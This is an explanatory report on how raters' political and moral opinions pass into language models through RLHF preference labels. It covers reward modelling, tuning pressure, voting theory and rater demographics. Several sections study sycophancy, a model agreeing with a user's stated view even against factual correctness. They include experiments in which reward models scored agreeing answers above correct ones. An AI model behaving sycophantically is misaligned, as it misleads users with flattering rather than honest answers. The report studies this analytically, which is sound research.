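# How the opinions of human raters enter language models through preference labels

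## How a rater's choice reaches a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Companies turn such a program into an assistant partly by asking people, called raters, to judge its work. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. After many thousands of these choices, the company adjusts the model so that it writes more answers like the ones raters picked. All the raters whose judgments go into one model make up its rater pool. The best-known form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can recognise one next to a worse one. Raters also hold opinions on politics, religion and morals, and a choice between two answers can express an opinion as easily as a judgment of quality.

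Suppose a user asks "Should cities cap rents?" without stating their own position. The model produces two answers, one arguing that caps protect tenants from losing their homes and the other that caps discourage building and make housing scarcer. Both are accurate, courteous and the same length, so the rater has to choose between two equally good answers. A rater who supports rent caps may find the first more convincing. This tendency to prefer the answer that matches one's own belief is called self-agreement. When it occurs, the rater's opinion determines which answer is chosen.

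### From the choice to the tuned model

The developer trains the model twice before any rater sees an answer. The first round uses a vast body of text and produces a base model, which can only continue a document. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a study of how people's preferences about AI differ, describes the base model as a document generator that reflects the biases in its data. Given the question about rents, the base model might continue with an essay, a forum argument or a list of further questions. It already has a kind of opinion distribution, made up of the probabilities it gives to each side of the question.

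The developer then trains the base model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Afterward, the model replies to questions instead of continuing them, and the developer can start collecting comparisons.

In the process Nathan Lambert describes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a rater reads a conversation with two candidate replies and marks a preference, often on a five- or eight-point scale that runs from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other. For training, developers commonly keep only which reply the rater preferred and discard how strongly. The resulting preference label consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. The label also omits the rater's reason, so a rater who chose a reply for its clearer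 prose and one who chose it because they favor rent caps produce the same label.

Some datasets collect several judgments of the same pair, but the disagreement between raters is often lost. After a majority vote, for example, a pair that split five raters three to two looks the same as one on which all five agreed. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, note that the major public preference datasets either use one rater per example or merge several raters' judgments into a single consensus label. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and plain error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

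The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The model learns to score chosen answers above rejected ones. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a high reward means that most people think the answer is good. If 65 of every 100 raters support rent caps and every rater chooses by opinion, the answer in favour of caps wins 65 comparisons in 100, and a reward model that fits those labels gives it the higher score. The reward model also scores answers that no rater has read, so the preference can spread beyond the pairs in which it first appeared.

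In the last step, preference tuning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe the balance between reward and penalty with a single number, β, which they interpret as optimization pressure. A larger β allows tuning to move the model further from its starting point to increase reward. Shapira and colleagues stress that optimization can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one. If this step makes the model more favorable to rent caps, the cause is what the reward model learned from the labels. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train on the labels directly.

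### Imprinting and sycophancy

The rater's opinion now affects the answer that every later user receives, although the user's own opinion played no part in this process. Imprinting is this shift in a model's default opinions towards those common in the rater pool, whoever the user is.

Sycophancy is a different and much better-known fault, in which a model agrees with the view that the current user has stated or implied. Shapira and colleagues define the bias behind it as a preference for whichever side the prompt signals, so it can favour opposite answers to the same question when two users lean opposite ways. They explicitly exclude a tilt towards one side of a debate, which is what imprinting is. With a pool in which most raters support rent caps, the two effects differ as follows.

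| What the user writes | Effect of imprinting alone | Effect of sycophancy alone |
|---|---|---|
| The question, with no view of their own | Towards caps | None |
| The question, plus support for caps | Towards caps | Towards caps |
| The question, plus opposition to caps | Towards caps | Against caps |

A researcher who tests a model only with users who share the rater pool's opinion cannot tell whether the model has learned to express that opinion or to agree with the user. Testing it with neutral prompts and with users who disagree with the pool can distinguish the two.

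Most research on opinion in preference labels has looked for sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that, of 23 features of the answers, agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Newer results suggest a weaker effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored answers in three datasets for how far they validated the user. The share of comparisons in which raters chose the more validating answer exceeded the share in which they chose the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by members of the public on an open website) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. In all three datasets,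 the two answers most often tied on validation.

These figures don't show whether imprinting occurs, because both analyses compare answers with the *user's* view. If equal numbers of users came from each side of a debate, such a measure could show no tilt even if the raters favoured the same side every time.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that self-agreement may produce sycophancy when the rater shares the user's belief. They expect this to be strongest when one person both writes the prompt and labels the answers, because the user and rater then share every belief. They conjecture, but do not test, that such "author-coupled" labeling yields more sycophantic models than labeling by independent raters. Lambert lists the same issue among the open questions in data collection and adds a practical obstacle to using independent raters, which is that in a multi-turn conversation someone has to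 choose an answer before the prompt writer can continue.

If the conjecture is right, having different people write the prompts and rate the answers would reduce sycophancy but not change self-agreement. Independent raters would still choose the answers they agree with. Their choices would no longer follow the prompt writer's beliefs, but would still follow the balance of opinion in the rater pool, which is the condition for imprinting.

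### Four links that can each be tested

For imprinting to occur, four things have to be true:

1. Raters' own views affect which answers they choose.
2. The answers in a pair differ in opinion.
3. The reward model picks up that difference.
4. Tuning on the reward moves the model's opinions by a noticeable amount.

A researcher can test each of these separately, and each could fail.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often answer such questions without a real opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the task. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency they found leaned in particular directions, so a large pool of raters would not simply average it away. Random noise would weaken imprinting, since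 it would favour neither side.

Quality control may not catch an opinion that most raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which deals with raters under sustained strain, argues that raters who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction, and a check that looks for disagreement between them then finds nothing wrong. A belief that nearly every rater holds would also pass this check, probably with a high agreement score.

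The answers may give raters little chance to express their opinions. Many requests concern code, recipes or travel plans. Even on a contested question, the two candidates are often similar, because developers prefer to collect labels on answers from the model in training or closely related models. Lambert reproduces a comparison ChatGPT once offered him in which the two replies were nearly identical in content. If both answers on rent caps give the same careful survey of arguments, a rater can't choose between them on political grounds. The influence of raters' opinions therefore depends on the value gap, which is the difference in stance between chosen and rejected answers across a dataset.

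Where a gap exists, the reward model may still link the reward to a different feature of the answers. Raters are known to favour long answers and certain formatting. If the answers in favour of caps also tend to be longer, the labels alone are not enough to tell which feature raters preferred.

Shapira and colleagues derived a formula showing that the amount by which tuning shifts any yes-or-no feature of an answer depends partly on how divided the model's answers were beforehand. They were studying sycophancy, but the formula applies equally to a feature such as "argues in favour of rent caps". Other things being equal, tuning shifts a model very little if it already takes one side 99 times in 100, and most if its answers are evenly split. If imprinting occurs, it should therefore be clearest on contested questions where the model has no strong prior leaning.

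A tuned model's agreement with its raters would not show that their labels caused it, because the agreement could have come from elsewhere. The pretraining text may already lean the same way, and Xu and colleagues think it likely that this text shapes a model's ideology more strongly than later training does. The example answers used in SFT may also take sides, whether people or models wrote them. The developer may set its own rules too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that post-training, the stages after pretraining, aims to produce an assistant that behaves according to the values in a document called Claude's constitution.

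### How much present training still rests on human labels

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the early pattern in 2022, using human example answers, a reward model trained on human comparisons, and then reinforcement learning. In a 2026 Interconnects podcast, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert said that, judging by public documents, developers have moved on from almost all of these parts. He guessed that they still use some human preference data but that synthetic data, which other models generate, now has a much bigger role. Reward models are still used too, but they are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning.

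Two methods have taken over much of the work of human raters. The first is training on checkable answers, where a program tests whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. This has reduced the human share of training as a whole, but it does not replace raters on questions like rent caps, because no program can check the answer. The second is AI feedback, in which a model compares the responses, sometimes under written principles. AI feedback does replace raters on contested questions, and it is far cheaper. In the lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Lambert estimates that a preference label costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI. He says AI feedback eventually became the default, while the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

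RLHF has a smaller role in published training recipes than it once did, but developers still use it. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA made training on checkable answers the primary stage of reinforcement learning, followed it with software engineering tasks, and applied RLHF last to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. Timbers said in the podcast that this kind of stage has gone out of fashion, but that NVIDIA saw large gains from it.

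A developer can now run RLHF without hiring any raters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, used a ready-made reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family for its RLHF stage and collected no new labels. That family still relies on human choices. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human raters labeled a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models then produced a "silver" set of labels conditioned on the human preferences. NVIDIA likewise trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on existing human comparisons, including votes from Chatbot Arena, mixed with synthetic safety data. These arrangements reduce the number of human labels per model, but they may also give a fairly small group of raters influence over many models whose developers never dealt with them.

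Anthropic says in *Teaching Claude why* that when it trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its alignment training (the part meant to shape values and conduct) used standard RLHF data from chats. It has since added documents about Claude's constitution, example answers that follow it, and a wider range of training environments. Its September 2026 system card still lists "preference selection" first among its crowd workers' jobs.

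## What theory predicts when raters disagree

If raters choose by opinion and training passes their choices on to the model, two standard formulas give the expected size of the shift in its behaviour. The first describes how a reward model turns choices into scores, and the second describes how preference tuning turns those scores into behaviour. Neither formula has a term for who the raters were or how many of them disagreed, and much of what theorists have found about minority views follows from that omission.

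### How a divided pool can produce a nearly unanimous model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. Training searches for the scores that best reproduce the raters' choices. For a single pair, the higher-scoring answer's lead equals the natural logarithm of its odds of winning.

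Let L be the view that cities should cap rents, and suppose that 70% of raters hold it. Every comparison sets an answer in favour of caps against an equally good answer opposing them, and each rater picks the answer that matches their own view 90% of the time. L then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of comparisons. The reward gap is ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. (It is a coincidence that the two figures look alike.)

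More generally, if a share s of the pool holds L and each rater follows their own view with probability a, the share of comparisons that L wins is

1/2 + (2s − 1)(2a − 1)/2

Because the two bracketed terms are multiplied, the lean disappears if the pool is evenly split or if raters ignore their own opinions. It also shrinks a lot if raters only slightly favor responses they agree with. If the same raters followed their own view only 60% of the time, L would win 54% of comparisons.

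The balance that preference tuning strikes between reward and staying near the starting model has an exact solution:

tuned probability = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a question with two sides, the formula multiplies the starting odds of L by e^(β × gap), or 1.94^β in the example. The table gives the share of answers that take side L after tuning.

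| Share of L before tuning | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 22% | 88% |
| 20% | 33% | 49% | 87% | 99% |
| 50% | 66% | 79% | 96% | over 99% |

If the model starts evenly split between the two sides, β = 1 reproduces the raters' win rate of 66%. At β = 5, the model takes side L about 96% of the time, although three raters in ten disagree. Even a model that began with 20% of its answers on side L ends at about 87% when β = 5. A divided pool of raters can therefore produce a model that almost always takes one side, even if no rater has an extreme view and the reward model records the 66% exactly. This happens because tuning pushes the model toward higher reward, not toward the raters' split, so a modest lead has a larger effect as β rises.

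Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even a preference of 51% to 49% produces a model that gives only the majority's answer if nothing holds the model near its starting point. Thin majorities have much less effect when a penalty discourages the model from moving away from that point. If 51% of the raters in the example held L, the reward gap would be 0.032, and β = 5 would move an evenly split model only to 54%. Reaching 96% would require a β of about 104. The theory therefore predicts near-unanimity mainly when the majority is clear and the optimization pressure is strong.

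It is hard to say which β is realistic. Xiao and colleagues ran experiments at settings equivalent to 1, 2 and 10 (their β is the strength of the penalty, the inverse of β here, so their 0.1 is 10). They calculate that at 10, a preference above 70% in the reward model becomes more than 99% in the tuned model. They also note that reward models often overfit their labels, which puts the scores on the wrong scale, and that β partly corrects for this. Developers may also stop training before the model reaches the optimum. The percentages in the table therefore illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for any particular model.

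### What decides the direction of the shift

In the example, every answer on one side gets the same score. Real answers on the same side differ in clarity, length and tone, and their rewards differ too. A theorem from Shapira and colleagues covers this case. Take any numerical feature g of an answer whose values stay within fixed limits. Tuning changes its average by

average of g after tuning − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z

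where the covariance runs over the answers that the starting model would write. It is positive when answers with more of the feature also tend to have a higher value of e^(β × reward). A researcher who samples the starting model and scores the samples with the reward model can therefore predict which way tuning will push, before any tuning takes place.

To apply this to imprinting, which Shapira and colleagues do not do, let g equal 1 when an answer takes side L and 0 when it doesn't. The shift then becomes

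p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of L, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(β × reward) among answers for and against L. With an even start and β = 1, this comes to 0.25 × 0.94 / 1.47 = 0.16, which is the move from 50% to 66%.

When β is small, a simpler test is enough. Tuning moves the model towards L if answers on side L have a higher average reward than opposing answers, a difference Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap. At high β this test can fail, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few answers with the best scores. In a version of their counterexample, every L answer scores 1, while 90% of opposing answers score 0 and 10% score 3. The average is 1 for L answers and 0.3 for opposing answers. From an even start, β = 0.5 raises L to 55%, but β = 2 cuts it to 15%. So a tuned model could oppose rent caps even if the reward model scores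 the typical argument for them higher. This could happen if the starting model occasionally writes an outstanding argument against caps that most raters would pick over anything on the other side.

The mean reward gap is a property of the reward model. To trace it back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, which here means comparisons between an answer for L and an answer against it. Only these pairs can raise one side's reward relative to the other's. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the log-odds that raters prefer the answer for L, averaged over the mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, this statistic equals the mean reward gap, and both are 0.66 in the rent example.

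The average log-odds can be negative for a side that wins most of its comparisons. Suppose that 19 of every 20 answers for L win 60% of their mixed comparisons, while the twentieth wins one in 10,000. L wins 57% of mixed comparisons, yet its average log-odds is slightly negative, at −0.08. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible at any win rate short of 100%. A dataset analyst who reports only how often one side wins could therefore get the direction of the shift wrong, although only if some pairs are very lopsided.

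The statistic and the mean reward gap can have opposite signs when no single set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices, which is likely when the raters are divided and there are several possible answers. In one example with four answers, the statistic is 0.32 and the mean reward gap is −0.07. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap is still guaranteed to be positive if the statistic exceeds a threshold, which rises with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

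Their experiments test the later part of this chain, from reward to behaviour. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a model generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually correct. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N answers and the one with the highest reward is kept, so a larger N acts like a larger β. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others. A model tuned with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also agreed with users more often than the supervised model it started from.

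This is fairly good evidence that the sign of the gap predicts the direction of the shift, since the models that wrote the scored answers were separate from the one under selection. The 30–40% figure is less certain. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may also differ in how assertive or encouraging they sound, and the researchers did not control for length. It's also unclear how well the figure applies to opinions, because the questions had right answers and some raters presumably rewarded accuracy. Questions about rent caps have no correct answer to reward, so the raters' own views might affect the reward more.

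### Whether the raters wrote the prompts

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled labelling makes models more sycophantic, and the rent example can illustrate this numerically. The table gives the share of comparisons that the L answer wins.

| View the prompt reveals | Prompt writers rate the answers | Independent raters from the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| Support for L | 90% | 66% |
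| Opposition to L | 10% | 66% |
| None | 66% | 66% |

When writers rate their own conversations, a prompt that reveals support for or opposition to L comes from a rater who holds that view and picks the matching answer 90% of the time. In both cases, the answer that agrees with the prompt therefore gets a higher reward, by ln 9 or about 2.2. The reward model has learned sycophancy, although the raters wanted only to see their own views. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, β = 1 makes it agree with such users 90% of the time, and β = 5 makes it agree practically always.

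With independent raters, L leads by 0.66 whatever the prompt's stance, so at β = 5 supporters and opponents both get the pool's majority view about 96% of the time.

The last row matters because many users never state a position. If a prompt doesn't hint at its writer's view, the writer could be anyone in the pool, so L wins 66% of comparisons even when writers rate the answers to their own prompts. Author-coupled labelling would therefore add sycophancy without removing imprinting.

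Overall totals cannot separate the two effects. If every prompt reveals a view and the prompt writers rate the answers, L still wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of all comparisons, the same as with independent raters. Counting how often raters choose the agreeing answer can also mislead. If 70% of prompt writers support L, independent raters will choose the agreeing answer in 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.34 = 56% of comparisons because most writers share the raters' majority view. An analyst could mistake this for a mild preference for flattery. Breaking down the win rates by the prompt's stance would avoid the mistake.

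The calculation assumes that self-agreement is the only source of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues mention that a rater may also favour the answer that feels more supportive of the user without sharing the user's belief. Independent raters could do this too, in which case separating the two roles would reduce sycophancy by less than the table implies.

### What voting theory says about minority views

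Real questions have more than two possible answers. Combining many people's choices among them into a single ranking is a kind of election, and social choice theory, the study of voting rules, has many results about who loses.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what it calls hidden context, which is anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. The rater's identity is an example, because developers pool the labels anonymously. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and a reward model that can assign any scores. Under these conditions, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average win rate against the others.

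This rule can favour a compromise when there are more than two answers. Suppose a third answer presents both sides fairly. 40% of raters rank the answer for caps first, the balanced answer second and the answer against caps last. Another 30% rank the balanced answer first, the answer for caps second and the answer against caps last. The remaining 30% rank the answer against caps first, the balanced answer second and the answer for caps last. If everyone chooses by their ranking, raters still prefer the answer for caps to the answer against by 70 to 30. But the balanced answer wins an average of 65% of its comparisons with the other two, while the answer for caps wins only 55%. Strong tuning would then produce a model that almost always declines to take a side.

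Minorities fare worst under Borda count when they care much more than everyone else about the outcome. An answer's score in effect depends on its position in each rater's ranking, regardless of how much is at stake for that rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its mostly high-income users. Most of them would rather see other information than details of Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so tuning makes the chatbot offer those details less often. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college. The researchers prove that comparisons alone do not always contain enough information to recover each answer's average benefit, so no improvement to the algorithm could reliably prevent this.

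The reward ranking does match the average benefit if the differences between raters amount to random noise of the same kind for every answer. Political opinion doesn't fit that description, since the same belief makes a rater value one answer more and its rival less. Whether it is bad to lose information about how strongly raters feel depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

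Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A supporter of rent caps who expects the neutral survey to win could mark it as worse than the answer against caps, which lowers the survey's score. An organised minority might gain influence this way, though the existence of this incentive does not show that raters misreport.

A reward model can at least detect that raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested them on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labels record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. In one version, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. They did not test whether the method detects political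 disagreement.

Xiao and colleagues find that the tuning step is a separate threat to minority views. They assume a perfect reward model and training that reaches the exact optimum, which rules out bad data and poor optimisation as causes. Minority answers can still almost vanish, which they call preference collapse. This can happen in the limiting case of no penalty, but they show that the penalty itself can also cause it by preserving the starting model's leanings. At β = 1, the tuned odds are the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds. In the first row of the earlier table, a model that starts with 1% of its answers on side L therefore ends at 2%, even though raters preferred L in 66% of comparisons. The minority among the raters loses out at high β, while at low β the losing view is whichever one the starting model seldom expressed, even if most raters held it.

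To see whether starting models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. This is limited evidence about opinions. The probability of a text shrinks with every added word, so two answers of different lengths can have very different probabilities, and the researchers suggest length as a cause. A model could also give one text a far higher probability than another and still be evenly split between the two sides across everything it might write.

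Their remedy changes the penalty to reward variety, so the optimal model reproduces the reward model's split. In the rent example, that split would be 66%, below the 70% who hold the view, because the raters' choices are noisy. The unmodified version made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text. A modified version reduced the mismatch with the reward model by about 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

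In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) instead measure how much people lose on average. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any model could achieve to the average value the method achieves. They use β for how reliably people's choices follow their values, but this report calls that quantity c because β already has another meaning here.

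They prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below (c/2)(1 + e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−c)), which is about 2.5 when c = 5. The proof depends on a minority with a strong preference. Suppose that 9% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 91% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.04. At c = 5, every comparison comes out almost exactly 50–50, so the labels barely distinguish the special answer from the others, even though it is worth about 2.5 times as much to the average person. The minority's strong preference is lost because a person can only choose an answer, however much it matters to them.

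RLHF does worse than this minimum. Its distortion for large c is at least about twice as high when there is no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, and can grow exponentially in c when there is one. In the exponential case, a large majority mildly prefers answer A to answer B, while a tiny minority strongly prefers B. Most comparisons are between one of these and a popular third answer, C. Because of the minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the starting model almost never writes C, tuning can only shift probability between A and B, and it favors B even though most raters prefer A.

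The construction works only if raters compared a very different mix of answers from the one the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two mixes are the same. A mismatch seems plausible when a developer reuses a ready-made reward model, as in the *Rufus-Air* recipe, because the reward model was trained on labels for other models' answers. This worst-case result shows that the majority's view will not always win, but it gives little indication of how often such reversals happen.

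Gölz and colleagues prefer Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which uses no scores and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. It achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion in all the settings they study. This guarantee concerns average benefit and doesn't ensure that minority views appear in the output. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives an example in which two groups of raters, one slightly larger than the other, prefer different answers. Both RLHF and NLHF choose the larger group's answer every time. The paper argues for methods whose output reflects each group's share of the raters.

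A guarantee for the whole population also does not extend to each group within it, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their algorithm learns a different mix of answers for different groups, if the system can tell which groups a user belongs to. In a test on human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. Tailoring answers to groups seems clearly right for coffee. On rent caps, it could give each political camp the answer it already prefers, which would replace a single imprint with something close to sycophancy.

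Gölz et al. and Brodkey et al. assume that the comparisons come from the model's own users. If a company hires raters instead, most users may hold a view that only a minority of raters share, and the model could then lose that view.

### Predictions that data can test

The formulas make several predictions that ratings, retraining experiments or tests of finished models could contradict.

1. **The lean should follow the pool.** When prompts state no view and the answers are equally good, a side's win rate should rise with the share of raters who hold that view. A pool with the opposite majority should reverse the result. If two politically opposed pools favour the same side, the cause is probably something else, such as better arguments or longer answers on that side.

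2. **The prompt's stance should matter more when its writer is the rater.** If self-agreement is the main mechanism, independent raters from the same pool should favour the same side whatever view the prompt reveals. A strong preference for agreement among independent raters would suggest that they reward supportiveness for its own sake.

3. **More pressure should carry the model past the raters' own split.** With the labels held fixed and a clear majority behind one side, raising β should move the model from something like 66% towards unanimity. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers should reverse the direction. How closely real DPO and PPO runs follow the formula is a matter for experiment.

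4. **Imprinting should shift every user's answers by the same amount in log-odds.** This need not look like an equal shift in percentages. Suppose the starting model already flatters people a little, taking side L for 80% of supporters and 20% of opponents. At β = 5, the example's reward gap would raise these figures to 99% and 87%. The opponents' answers move much further in percentage points, although the underlying push is identical.

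5. **Near-unanimity should appear during preference tuning.** Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion, a pattern associated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The formula could produce such answers from a divided pool, but if a model is already that one-sided before preference tuning begins, the raters' labels are not the explanation.

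## Who the raters are and whether their views show in their ratings

When raters disagree, how far their labels favor a view depends on s, the share of raters who hold it, and a, the probability that a rater follows their own view. A researcher would need to know both to predict what a particular model absorbed. Developers have published some facts about their raters, mostly between 2020 and 2022, that give indirect evidence about s. Evidence about a comes from studies of how people rate, few of which were designed to measure it.

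### The rater surveys of 2020 to 2023

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reports a survey of 21 of the people who had compared summaries. They came from a range of backgrounds but skewed White and American. The paper argues that when people might disagree about what a model should do, the raters should include members of the groups it will affect.

InstructGPT had about 40 raters, 19 of whom answered a voluntary, anonymous survey that OpenAI published in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Fourteen respondents were under 35, and 17 had an undergraduate or master's degree. The nationality percentages imply four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries.

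Ten of the 19 described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what developers disclose about their training, gives this 53% as the share of raters based in Southeast Asia, but the question was about ethnicity, not location. The published list has no South Asian category, so some of the Bangladeshi and Indian raters may have chosen Southeast Asian as the nearest option.

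The survey covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics or religion, so it gives no value of s for a question like rent caps. The raters also had few chances to choose responses based on their opinions. OpenAI's contractors marked 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model as requests for opinionated content and 1.1% as requests for a moral judgment.

DeepMind discouraged its chatbot Sparrow from giving political opinions. One prompt printed in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) includes a sample exchange in which a user asks the assistant to compare two US presidents. The assistant replies that it was trained not to have opinions on political, social or religious issues. If both answers in a pair follow that example, the rater can't favor one for expressing an opinion they share.

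Anthropic's raters for HH-RLHF all worked from the United States, mostly through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Chalkidis summarises their demographics as 68% White, about 80% aged 45 or younger, and more than 70% with a degree. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the roughly 20 most prolific workers accounted for about 80% of the data when Anthropic decided whom to keep on.

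A group that small can have a clear majority by chance. If half the population supports rent caps, 20 people picked at random will split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time, and 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time. A 14 to 6 split is the 70% majority in the rent example. So even a developer who recruits without political bias could end up with raters who mostly favor one side.

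Other surveys from these years also found pools that were young, highly educated or mostly male. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers to provoke models into harmful answers. Of the 115 who completed a survey, 66% had at least a college degree, twice the 32.9% in US Census data. The share who identified as White, 79%, was close to the census figure of 75.8%. In *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on an early chatbot, Google reports that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its crowdworkers and that the pool might not reflect the chatbot's users. The volunteers who built the open dataset in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) were mostly men, judging by 270 survey answers.

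Age and education often correlate with political opinion, so these figures give some reason to expect the raters to lean one way politically. They don't show the direction or size of that lean on a particular question. For example, most raters in one pool could support rent caps while most in another pool with the same reported demographics oppose them.

### Disclosure since 2022

Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The audit covered ten questions about each family, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. Nearly all the detail came from papers published in 2022 and 2023.

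The audit found no information about who the raters were for GPT-4 and its successors. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says only that it works with several "data work platforms", which manage the workers. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not say whether these include preference labels. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, nearly nine times as many as HH-RLHF contains, but did not publish the number of raters or their demographics. The Gemma and Qwen documents contained no information about the raters. Xu and colleagues cite the audit to support their conclusion that reporting on raters' backgrounds and training virtually stopped after 2022.

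Commercial secrecy may be one reason for the decline, but Chalkidis thinks it has more to do with developers now focusing on reasoning and other new abilities, having little new to report about human feedback, and relying more on AI feedback. The audit also cites journalists' reports since 2023 that companies outsource this work around the world, mainly to poorer countries. None of the developers' documents it covered acknowledge this. If these reports describe current practice, the American pools of 2022 are a poor guide to who rates answers today.

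Xu and colleagues suggest that developers borrow methods from opinion surveys: define the population they want to represent, recruit to quotas, record facts about each rater, and reweight the results. In the rent example, suppose 70% of raters but only 50% of users support caps. Counting each supporter's label as 5/7 and each opponent's as 5/3 would make the two sides equal, as they are among users. The developer would have to know each rater's opinion to do this. Weights based on age or nationality would help only to the extent that those traits correlate with opinion.

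### Why group differences are hard to interpret

Some datasets keep each rater's scores separate, so researchers can compare groups. In PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), people scored AI answers on a 100-point scale. For DICES (2023), Aroyo and colleagues recruited a wide range of raters to judge AI safety, so that researchers could study how the ratings relate to demographics. Sap and colleagues had earlier found that people's beliefs, as well as their identities, influence what language they label as toxic. The effect of beliefs is closer to self-agreement, although those people weren't choosing between two AI answers.

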